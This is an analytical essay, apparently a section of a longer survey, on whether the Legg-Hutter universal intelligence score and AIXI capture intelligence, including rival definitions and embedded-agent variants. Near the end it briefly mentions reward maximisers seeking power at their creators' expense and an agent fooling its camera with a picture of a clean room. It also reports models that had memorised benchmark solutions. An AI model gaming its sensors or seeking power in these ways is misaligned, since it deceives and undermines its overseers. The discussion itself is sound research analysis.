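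Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, for any class of environments and any prior, the most intelligent agents are exactly those that maximise expected reward under that prior. Leike calls this unsurprising given how the measure works. Because the result holds for every prior, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. If we put all the weight on chess, the same proof shows that a perfect chess player is the most intelligent agent possible. In the earlier example with three environments, agent A scored about 0.264 and agent B about 0.195. If we reverse the weights so that the most complex environment counts most, B scores 0.289 and A scores 0.170.

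Deriving a scale from an ideal case is legitimate. In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined absolute temperature through an ideal heat engine that nobody could build. The definition caused no problem because experimenters could compare the new scale with gas thermometers, and the two agreed closely. The reasoning about AIXI is viciously circular only if someone cites AIXI's top rank as evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

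Legg and Hutter come close to arguing in a circle when they list the connection with AIXI among the reasons to accept their definition. They argue, however, that AIXI has good properties besides its rank. They cite Hutter's theorem on convergence to optimal performance, which covers prediction, classification and bandit problems, where an agent must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. This theorem is not true by definition, but it concerns an ideal agent at the top of the scale, whereas Legg and Hutter go on to infer that any agent with a very high score is extremely powerful and general. The theorem also measures performance by reward, and the critics are asking, among other things, whether collecting reward amounts to intelligence.

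Leike observes that scoring very low on the scale is just as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. To avoid every reward, an agent with the lowest possible score would have to predict its environments about as well as AIXI does. The scale ranks this agent as the least intelligent possible, but few people would agree.

### The sentence and the equation

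Legg and Hutter present their argument as moving from expert definitions to a single sentence, and from that sentence to an equation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg wrote with Joel Veness, follows the same order. But Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the research went the other way. They already had an equation about agents, rewards and environments when they condensed ten definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the equation may have influenced what they noticed.

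Legg and Hutter's sentence leaves out several things that their equation has no term for, which gives some support to this suspicion. The American Psychological Association's definition begins with the ability to understand complex ideas, and Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, put judgement or "good sense" at the centre of his. Legg and Hutter mention neither because they treat such abilities as means to success. A psychologist with a favourite model of reasoning might have kept the reasoning and treated success as its by-product. Legg and Hutter also leave out limits on time or computing power, which several AI researchers include in their definitions.

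However, others had defined intelligence in similar terms before AIXI existed. In 1991 the engineer James Albus wrote of acting appropriately in an uncertain environment and succeeding in a large variety of circumstances. In 1995 the computer scientist David Fogel called a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds Legg and Hutter's sentence similar to many definitions that relate intelligence to performance in decision making. Schaul and colleagues also remark that the formal definition matches mainstream informal ones well, although Schaul and Schmidhuber worked at the same Swiss institute as Legg. Legg and Hutter's sentence is therefore probably not a mere by-product of the equation.

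The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ has no comparable support. None of the ten definitions mentions weighting environments by simplicity, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* explicitly rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weight entered the score from Solomonoff's theory by way of AIXI, so on this point the charge of circularity is largely right. (Whether anyone can justify a preference for simplicity without circularity is a further question, about induction.)

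Some adjustment between a concept and a theory is normal. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought we justify rules of inference this way: we amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. The process is respectable as long as both the concept and the theory are open to revision. Legg and Hutter did let the concept shape their equation at least once, when they capped total reward because they thought intelligence involves learning quickly. But they did not change the equation to account for understanding or limited resources, and argued instead that the concept of intelligence does not require them.

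This makes the fit between the sentence and the equation weaker evidence than it first appears, though the circle is not vicious. A better check would be to give the same ten definitions to people who have never seen the equation and ask them for a summary. Legg and Hutter do not report doing this.

### What would count as an independent link

An independent link is a reason that someone could accept without first accepting the model. It need not be a proof. For the Legg-Hutter score, any of the following would qualify:

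- an analysis that starts from plain facts about intelligent agents and shows step by step that they lead to this equation;
- a short list of conditions that any measure of intelligence should meet, with a proof that only this score meets them;
- a second formal definition, developed from a different idea, that provably ranks agents in the same order;
- a pair of formal conditions, one clearly sufficient and the other clearly necessary for one agent to be more intelligent than another, with a theorem that they coincide;
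- evidence that the score predicts the things we otherwise attribute to intelligence, as IQ tests predict performance at school.

Nobody can test the last of these directly because the score is incomputable, but computable variants of it allow partial tests. Logicians have met several of the other standards for the concept of computability, which was also informal before 1936, so those standards are not impossible.

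### Turing's clerk

The informal concept in that case is an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines this as a finite set of exact instructions that produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, and that an unaided human could carry out, at least in principle. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective method can.

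Alan Turing argued for the Church-Turing thesis by considering a human clerk who calculates with pen and paper. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) sets out the steps. The shape of the writing surface makes no difference to a calculation, so a long tape divided into cells can replace the paper. The clerk uses only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, most would be impossible to tell apart, and a string of simple symbols can replace a complicated one. At each step the clerk can read and change only a limited number of symbols, and can shift attention only a limited distance along the tape. The clerk also has finitely many states of mind, because written notes can replace any extra ones. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next. A device with these features is a Turing machine.

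The converse is easy to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a Turing machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions. A person could follow them without insight or ingenuity.

Every premise in this argument is about a person with a pen, so someone who had never heard of Turing machines could accept or dispute it. Turing's student Robin Gandy later reached the same conclusion about mechanical devices from the physical premises that a bounded region holds only finitely many distinguishable parts and that signals travel at a limited speed. Ladha and colleagues call the thesis "a rare and unusually successful case of explication".

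Legg and Hutter's step-by-step construction is the nearest counterpart for intelligence. Its early steps, such as requiring an agent to send and receive signals of some kind, are about as plausible as Turing's. The later steps leave more to choice. Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results into a weighted average, but they do not show that intelligence has to be an average. One could instead count the environments in which the agent does acceptably well, or look at its worst results. They halve the weight with each extra bit because that seems natural, and Turing's analysis of the clerk has no equivalent step. They invoke the Church-Turing thesis to argue that no well-defined measure could be broader than theirs, but at most this supports their choice of which environments to include, not how much each should count.

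Ladha and colleagues run into a similar difficulty with the concept of feasibility. Computer scientists commonly call a problem feasible if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Ladha and colleagues repeat Turing's argument with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of paper and time. They obtain a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that the limit must be a polynomial. The informal premises about intelligence may likewise support a measure of success across many environments without determining how much weight each environment should get.

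### Separate definitions that agree

Turing's machine was one of several definitions of computability from the 1930s. Alonzo Church used a calculus of functions, and Kurt Gödel, Jacques Herbrand and Stephen Kleene developed another definition from systems of equations. These very different definitions provably cover the same functions. This is good evidence that they describe something real, though they could also share a mistake. Gödel found Church's argument that these are the functions we ordinarily call computable inadequate. In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church recognised that Turing's analysis made the match with the ordinary notion evident. The analysis later convinced Gödel too.

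For intelligence, one candidate is Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which appeared in 1998, before AIXI. But its designers also started from Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's theory. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes the definition behind the C-Test as an instance of Legg and Hutter's, so we should expect some agreement between the two.

W. D. Smith's definition, in an unpublished report of 2006, comes closer to independent discovery. An algorithm sets the agent a series of problems and grades its answers. The agent may revise an answer as often as it likes before moving on, and its intelligence is its total score as a function of time. Smith called his work largely a "rediscovery of recent work by Marcus Hutter", but Legg and Hutter think he overstated the resemblance. His problems must be solvable in polynomial time, and the agent's actions do not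 change its surroundings. He also leaves it to other researchers to supply the problems, which is enough to rule out a proof that the two definitions rank agents alike.

Solomonoff's predictor has a somewhat better claim to this kind of support, since it can be constructed from random programs or from weighted hypotheses, and both constructions lead to the same family of distributions. But both come from the theory of computation and favour short programs, so their agreement does not show that an ideal learner must favour short programs.

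A derivation from axioms could provide the link without a second definition. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such a derivation for expected utility, proving that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few plain conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. The Legg-Hutter score appears to have no such derivation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) examines structural properties of several ways of comparing agents, but it works within Legg and Hutter's framework. No independently developed formalisation seems to converge on the score either.

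### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In 1967, the logician Georg Kreisel published another way to connect an informal concept with a formal one. His example was logical validity, and according to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), his argument still plays a role in debates about it. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true purely because of its logical form, as "every cat is a cat" is. *From foundations to applications* (2026) sets out the argument for first-order logic, the standard logic of words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some".

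1. If a sentence is derivable by the standard rules of first-order logic, then it is informally valid.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, then it is true in every set-theoretic model, a model being an exactly specified situation in which one can check whether the sentence is true. A model in which it was false would be a counterexample.
3. If a sentence is true in every such model, then it is derivable by the standard rules. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

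Together these premises trap informal validity between two formal notions that the theorem proves to be equal:

$$\text{derivable} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{informally valid} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{true in every model} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{derivable}$$

The vague notion in the middle therefore applies to exactly the same sentences as the precise ones. Each of the first two premises is a modest claim in one direction, not a definition of validity, so people can accept both while disagreeing about what validity is. The argument is still not pure mathematics. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, stresses that one must first affirm a relationship between the informal concept and its formal bounds, and no theorem can do that.

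Peter Smith (2010) defends a version of the argument for computability in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* and admits that his is the minority position. Bringsjord takes the opposing side in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*. Even Turing's analysis may be circular. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2016) points out that Turing machines operate on symbols, not numbers. To say which numerical function a machine computes, we have to match symbols with numbers, and that matching must itself be computable. Rescorla concludes that Turing did not give a non-circular analysis of computability, but he still accepts that the thesis picks out the right functions. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that an account of intelligence be entirely free of circularity. It could be enough to show that the score ranks agents correctly.

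A squeezing argument for the score might begin with two premises. If agent A gets at least as much reward as agent B in every environment, and more in some, A is more intelligent than B. If A is more intelligent than B, A must get more reward than B in at least one environment. Someone who accepts reward as the measure of success could grant both premises without having heard of AIXI. But they settle very little. Deep Blue beats most people at chess and loses to them at nearly everything else, so neither meets the sufficient condition for being more intelligent than the other, and both meet the necessary one. Any weighting that gives every environment some positive weight satisfies both premises, so they provide no reason to prefer $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Closing the gap would take a further premise about which environments matter more, and that is what is in dispute.

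The ordinary concept of intelligence may also have no exact boundary. In *Squeezing arguments* (2010), Peter Smith observes that some informally introduced concepts, such as that of a computable function, seem to have a completely determinate extension (the set of things they apply to). But a computable function is one that can be calculated by an effective method, and "effective method" is a technical term with stated conditions. With intelligence, people can agree about everything a child and an adult can do and still disagree about which is more intelligent. If the concept does not settle such cases, no argument can show that a formula settles them as the concept requires.

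### Judging the score by its fruits

A follower of Carnap may reject the demand, because nobody had to prove that degrees centigrade match our sense of warmth before using a thermometer. On this view, Legg and Hutter may choose $2^{-K(\mu)}$ freely and justify the choice by its results. They come close to saying this when they argue that an agent with a high score would be an impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology, whether or not one considers the score a measure of intelligence.

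The reply is legitimate, but it changes what its defenders have to show. They now need results comparable to the gas laws for temperature, and a formula's exactness and elegance are not such results. Ladha and colleagues draw a similar distinction for polynomial time. Many of the usual arguments show that it is a useful assumption for computer scientists but do not settle whether it is the right account of feasibility.

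Some fruits of a formal definition also depend on its matching the informal concept, which is unnecessary according to the reply. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any formula of first-order logic is valid. In 1936 Church and Turing each proved that there is none, but strictly speaking their theorems are about formal definitions of computability. They answer the original question only if those definitions cover every mechanical procedure. Likewise, a theorem that no computer program can score above a certain level on the Legg-Hutter scale would establish a limit on machine intelligence only if the scale measures intelligence.

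Schaul and colleagues set out to turn the score into a practical test. They replaced $K$ with a measure that also takes running time into account, limited the time an agent can use, and restricted the environments to games. If such tests are useful, much of the benefit may come from testing agents on many different tasks, which does not depend on Legg and Hutter's weights.

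## The view that the models formalise the wrong concept

Critics who ask for an independent link between the Legg-Hutter score and intelligence could in principle get one. Others think there is no such link because intelligence is something else, and most of them have their own definition. They object that the score ignores the limits under which real minds work, confuses having a skill with being able to acquire one, or covers the wrong range of abilities, or that AIXI stands outside the world in which it is supposed to act.

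Some of these critics would accept the equation if it included another term or restricted which agents it ranks. Others would not call an agent intelligent even if it had the highest possible score.

### Working with too little

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, and works in real time, so a new task may arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. He also requires it to be open to any kind of experience, including experience that contradicts its beliefs.

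The only thing AIXI lacks is knowledge of which environment it is in. It can go through $10^{80}$ possible futures before each move, and in Legg and Hutter's framework no time passes in the environment while it does so. An agent that thinks for a billion years about each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. AIXI also starts with every hypothesis it will ever have, so experience can only change their weights.

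Wang argues that unlimited computation removes the problem that intelligence exists to solve. A person who has lost their keys has to decide where to look first, which memories to trust and when to give up, but an agent that can check every possibility doesn't have to make these decisions. Given unlimited time, a fairly short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but few people would say it understands the game deeply. Attention, rules of thumb and analogies save effort, so an agent with unlimited computation has little use for them.

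Legg and Hutter call a clause about limited resources either superfluous or wrong. Their hypothetical rat that is as capable as a person is a good counterexample to any definition that divides ability by brain size. Wang's definition instead makes limited resources a condition of being intelligent at all. The rat and the person both meet that condition, so the definition doesn't rank the rat higher. The clause isn't superfluous either, because it would exclude AIXI, the agent their theory puts at the top of the scale.

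Legg and Hutter's other example is harder for Wang to answer. Suppose a new kind of computer removed all limits, and a machine built from it cured diseases and wrote good novels. Wang would have to say that this machine was not intelligent, which most people would probably find strange. He could reply that a pocket calculator also gets its answers without being good at arithmetic in the way a child can be. But we hesitate to call the calculator good at arithmetic partly because it can do nothing else, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine that can do everything.

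Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, starts from the same limits and reaches a milder conclusion. In the 1990s he and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of bounded optimality, which asks for the best program on a given machine instead of the best action in a given situation. If $M$ is the machine and $P_M$ the set of programs that it can run, the bounded-optimal program is

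$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p\in P_M} V(p, M, E)$$

where $V(p, M, E)$ is the expected value of running $p$ on $M$ in a class of environments $E$. The world keeps moving while the machine computes. A program for a car that brakes in a fifth of a second on a rough guess therefore beats one that works out the perfect manoeuvre after the crash. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, and the machine can actually run it.

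The best program may depend on fine details of the machine, which makes the standard hard to work with. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality is compatible with Legg and Hutter's equation. One can use their weighted environments as $E$, add a clock to each, and look for the program with the highest score among those that the machine $M$ can run. Russell would therefore restrict the agents and penalise them for taking time, whereas Wang denies outright that the equation matches the concept of intelligence. Russell's objection is easier to defend on the evidence of how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence".

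### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Anyone who wants to know whether a child is good at algebra can set her a test. To find out whether she is clever, one would also want to know how much coaching she has had. The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition around this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. In outline:

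$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\;\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

For example, suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, and generalising is equally difficult for both. In made-up units, both start with 10 units of knowledge, but the first needs 90 units of practice and the second needs 990. The first is ten times as intelligent as the second with respect to this game. A third program that needs no practice, because its programmers built in 1,000 units of strategic knowledge, is only as intelligent as the second.

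*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) summarises Chollet's measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required, and adds that one can quantify these terms in different ways. Chollet quantifies them with algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity. So he uses much the same tools as Legg and Hutter but disagrees with them about what to measure.

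Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience because a designer with enough of either can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that hardly generalises at all. A recent case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that OpenAI stopped publishing results on it in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. A model that has already seen the solution may get full marks without having had to work anything out. (The same audit found that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests, so the scores were unreliable in more than one way.)

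Legg and Hutter also observed in 2006 that memory and arithmetic tasks, which once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence and appear in some intelligence tests, are trivial for a machine and so reveal nothing about its intelligence. Chollet's distinction explains this well, because a person who multiplies large numbers quickly has usually acquired the skill, whereas the machine got it from its builders.

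The Legg-Hutter score's cap on total reward already counts against agents that need a lot of experience, but the score makes no allowance for prior knowledge. If programmers worked out good policies for the thousand simplest environments and built them into an agent, the agent would get full credit for their work. AIXI might do well by Chollet's standard, because it learns from little data and its prior favours no particular task beyond the preference for short programs. His objection is mainly to how the score ranks other agents.

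Chollet also thinks a measure of intelligence needs a scope. He would compare general AI with human intelligence on tasks that people and machines approach with similar basic knowledge, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles he designed. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for every possible agent, including ones that share none of our basic knowledge. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* argues that more efficient learners can also acquire a wider range of skills, which would recover some of that breadth. This argument holds only if efficiency on one kind of task carries over to others, and it may not.

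Chollet's definition has trouble with ordinary usage too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. We do sometimes judge people by capacity. For example, a mathematician who proves a famous theorem after twenty years of work doesn't seem less intelligent because it took so long.

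Legg and Hutter could answer Chollet as they answered the proposal about limited resources, by saying that how well an agent performs matters, not how efficiently it came to do so. That answer suits someone who wants to know what a finished machine can do. It is less convincing as an account of the word "intelligence", which teachers and employers commonly use for the ability to learn things one has not been taught. Chollet can keep an average over tasks and a measure of success in each, so he is asking for added terms, but they are large and could change which of two agents ranks higher.

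### Too weak for an insect, too broad for a human

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further, arguing that Legg and Hutter's definition cannot capture even the intelligence of an insect. They prefer a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce, as an ant can. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the Legg-Hutter definition has no place for movement or for active perception, as when a predator watches and follows its prey. They also say that adding up rewards step by step cannot represent the irregular rewards in a fruit fly's life. As evidence, they point out that algorithms trained by reward do not adapt to natural surroundings as ants and termites do when they colonise a house.

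Much of this rests on a misunderstanding of the mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith describe the environment $\mu$ as static, but $\mu$ gives the probability of the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. It can contain seasons, prey that runs away, and rewards that depend on something the agent did a year ago. Moving and turning one's head are actions, and what one sees afterwards is an observation. Their evidence about algorithms also fits Legg and Hutter's view. A program that can play one game but cannot find its way around a house scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure for that reason.

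Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine intelligence in general is more serious. They call organisms, conversations and the weather complex systems. In a complex system, new kinds of elements and interactions keep appearing, context changes how the parts behave, and the process is non-ergodic, roughly meaning that watching one history for a long time does not reveal the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$, but a single player's wealth over a long run typically shrinks by about 5% per round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.949$. If every player starts with \$100, then after a hundred rounds the average would be about \$13,000 and the median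 player would have about 52 cents.

Machine learning usually assumes that new data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human behaviour and its surroundings, so success in training never guarantees success later. They conclude that nobody will ever have adequate models for a machine with general intelligence.

The assumption matters for much of machine learning, but Solomonoff's predictor doesn't need it. Its predictions converge whenever the true distribution is among its hypotheses, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this requires neither ergodicity nor a future that resembles the past. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that people cannot obtain the equations and starting conditions of a complex system, which for a brain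 would involve about $10^{26}$ particles. They say they are not claiming that the system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, which leaves open that some program describes it correctly. Their argument therefore bears on what engineers can build but not on the definition, since Legg and Hutter never supposed that anyone would write down the true $\mu$.

As an argument about engineering, it also has critics. *What Is a Machine?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, objects that they assume a present-day kind of AI, in which training on data produces an algorithm for a digital computer, and that other routes are conceivable. One might add that people also cope with complex systems without exact models of them.

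The gamble does raise a problem for AIXI, though Landgrebe and Smith do not use it this way. An agent that maximises expected wealth accepts the bet in every round and almost certainly ends up poor. It is at least debatable whether this is intelligent. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward rules out wealth itself as the reward, and a designer could make the agent refuse the bet by rewarding something that grows more slowly than wealth. The problem is therefore how to choose the reward, and it is no reason to deny that an agent which pursues its reward well is intelligent.

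Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made a different objection to the definition's breadth in December 2025. He said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that "we think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion". For example, he said people are bad at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once.

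Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. He called a system general if its architecture can "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense" learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and today's foundation models (large models trained on broad data) come close to this. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

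Neither Hassabis nor LeCun gives a very good description of the score that Legg and Hutter call "universal intelligence". Hassabis's general intelligence is a capacity that a system either has or lacks in principle, so even a hopelessly slow learner could have it, whereas the Legg-Hutter score comes in degrees and is low for a slow learner, which gets little reward. LeCun's argument doesn't refute the score, because human specialisation is compatible with any middling value of it.

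LeCun's account of intelligence is close to AIXI. According to The Decoder, he thinks intelligence is predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, and AIXI's equation consists of those two parts. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing the goal of general intelligence with intelligence that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill. In the equation, this would replace the weight for simplicity with a weight for importance. One argument for this change is that the expert definitions don't support the simplicity weight. But someone would have to decide what is important, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

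The post *General intelligence test* bases a similar doubt on the "no free lunch" theorems. No algorithm can do well in every environment, because a cleverer being could always design an environment that punishes that algorithm. The post concludes that truly general intelligence is impossible, even though we have an intuitive notion of it. Its subtitle, "no domains of stupidity", suggests a less demanding standard. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't impose that standard, because an agent can fail completely in a low-weight environment with almost no effect on its score. People who think a general intelligence should have no such gaps would want to consider an agent's worst results as well as its average.

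### An agent outside its world

AIXI relates to its environment much as a person relates to a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's mind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses this comparison and calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, so an injury to its brain or a fault in its processor can change how it thinks.

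AIXI's equation separates the agent from its environment. No program $q$ has to predict the actions, because AIXI chooses them and supplies them to the program as input. The later $\max$ operators also represent AIXI as still present in every future cycle and choosing as well as it does now.

AIXI also cannot find itself among its hypotheses, for the same reason that it cannot find another AIXI there when the two play a game. More precisely, Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, even if the class includes environments that a program can only approximate from below. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't help, because an agent that plans over the larger class in the same way is harder to compute than anything in that class. AIXI can learn a great deal about a computer in the room that carries out its choices, but it cannot consider the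 hypothesis that the computer is making those choices.

In a standard illustration, an AIXI agent with a body and a tendency to experiment considers dropping an anvil on its own head. A person knows that this would end all their experiences, but AIXI looks for short programs that fit its experience so far, in which observations have always continued. A program that stops at the moment of impact usually needs extra bits to specify the stop, so it gets less weight than one that produces further observations.

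The standard theory does allow for death, because it includes programs that may stop printing and so leaves some probability unassigned. Earlier work treated this missing probability as a chance of dying, after which the agent gets no reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. They find it just as natural to regard it as ignorance, since a program that has stopped printing makes no further predictions.

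In one example, an agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each time the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the first action is worth $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. Always choosing the second is worth 2/3, the sum of the terms $2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t}$, where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount and the other is the chance of having survived. The cautious policy has the higher value because the usual formula in effect gives death a value of zero. If every reward were negative, the same formula would make death attractive.

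Wyeth and Hutter then replace rewards with utilities. The agent assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations instead of adding up a signal that somebody else sends. This permits agents with other goals, such as one that seeks surprising observations to learn from. The designer now has to decide explicitly what a history that breaks off is worth. If the designer treats the missing probability as ignorance, the agent can average values with the Choquet integral, which here means assuming the worst about whatever the hypotheses leave open. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for ordinary rewards this gives the same value as the standard formula.

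Using utilities instead of rewards addresses part of the complaint that a running total of rewards cannot represent what an animal cares about. Wyeth and Hutter hope it will also help with the danger that a reward maximiser may seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators choose. But the agent is still modelled as outside the world, and the utilities still depend on its own inputs and outputs. An agent that wants its camera to show a clean room can do well by putting a picture of one in front of the camera, unless its other observations would reveal this.

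### Does the separation make AIXI's intelligence subjective?

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) argues that separating mind from world is a flaw in the concept of intelligence that AIXI formalises. He distinguishes a mind $f_1$, an interpreter $f_2$ that runs it (the reference machine), and a reality $f_3$ in which it succeeds or fails. AIXI is a choice of $f_1$, but its performance depends on the combination $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. It is guaranteed to get the highest score only if it runs on the same machine that the score uses to weigh environments. Bennett concludes that any claim about the intelligence of $f_1$ alone is subjective. His remedy comes from enactivism, the view in cognitive science that thinking is the activity of a body in its surroundings, as when someone does a sum with pen and paper. If mind and world are parts of one system that the universe itself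 runs, there is no interpreter between them.

Bennett's alternative drops the separate agent and environment, the sequence of actions and the numerical reward. It leaves only a task, which a decision completes or fails to complete. A learner gets examples of successful decisions and has to find a model that covers them. AIXI would favour the shortest program, while Bennett favours the "weakest" model, the one that can complete the widest variety of tasks. For instance, a list of the sums a child has seen and the general rule of addition both give the right answers to those sums. The rule is weaker in his sense because it also completes sums the child has not seen.

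Bennett assumes that a physical system has finitely many basic states and operations, which makes weakness computable. He proves that, in his framework, maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for the best performance, and that minimising description length is neither. In his experiments, maximising weakness also did substantially better than minimising description length.

If these results hold up, they count against the idea that intelligence is always a matter of compression. But as with AIXI, the proof shows only that a certain learner is best by a particular definition of success, here Bennett's. Someone still has to argue that this definition captures intelligence. Bennett would say that the body and the universe fix the vocabulary of states and operations used to describe a task, but anyone who applies the theory still has to choose a vocabulary, and a different choice might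 change which model is weakest.

It is also unclear whether dualism causes the subjectivity. A universal prior needs a reference machine whether the agent is inside or outside the world. Even a passive predictor has to choose one, although the choice then has only a limited effect on the number of errors. Dualism and the choice of reference machine seem to be separate problems, so solving the first may not solve the second.

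### Putting the agent inside

The most direct repair treats actions and observations as one long sequence and predicts both with Solomonoff's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They chose the simplest environment they could, one that repeats the agent's last action back to it. A child would soon see the pattern, but for some sequences of actions the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. These sequences are incomputable, and fitting them interferes with the mixture's predictions of the observations.

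The failure is less serious than it seems, because joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. If the predictions are also rescaled at each step so that the probabilities add up to one, the mixture learns every deterministic environment, however the actions are chosen. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. Its hypotheses also include programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what other programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. With the oracle, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers,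 so it can appear among its own hypotheses. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter are less persuaded by a more radical proposal from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The proposal seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

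Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, built on reflective oracles in a November 2025 paper. Their agents have beliefs about universes that contain both the agent and its environment, so an agent must predict its own actions and learn about itself from what it does. The prior still favours shorter programs. The paper proves that the true universe can be among such an agent's hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind, so that each can learn to predict the others while they are predicting it. This addresses the gap Hutter had identified when two AIXI agents play a game.

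It also changes what the agents do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. If each agent treats its choice as independent of its twin's, it defects, because defecting yields more whatever the twin does. Both then get 1. An embedded agent knows that its twin will choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning follows from the prior. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what another agent will do, so not everyone will consider the change an improvement.

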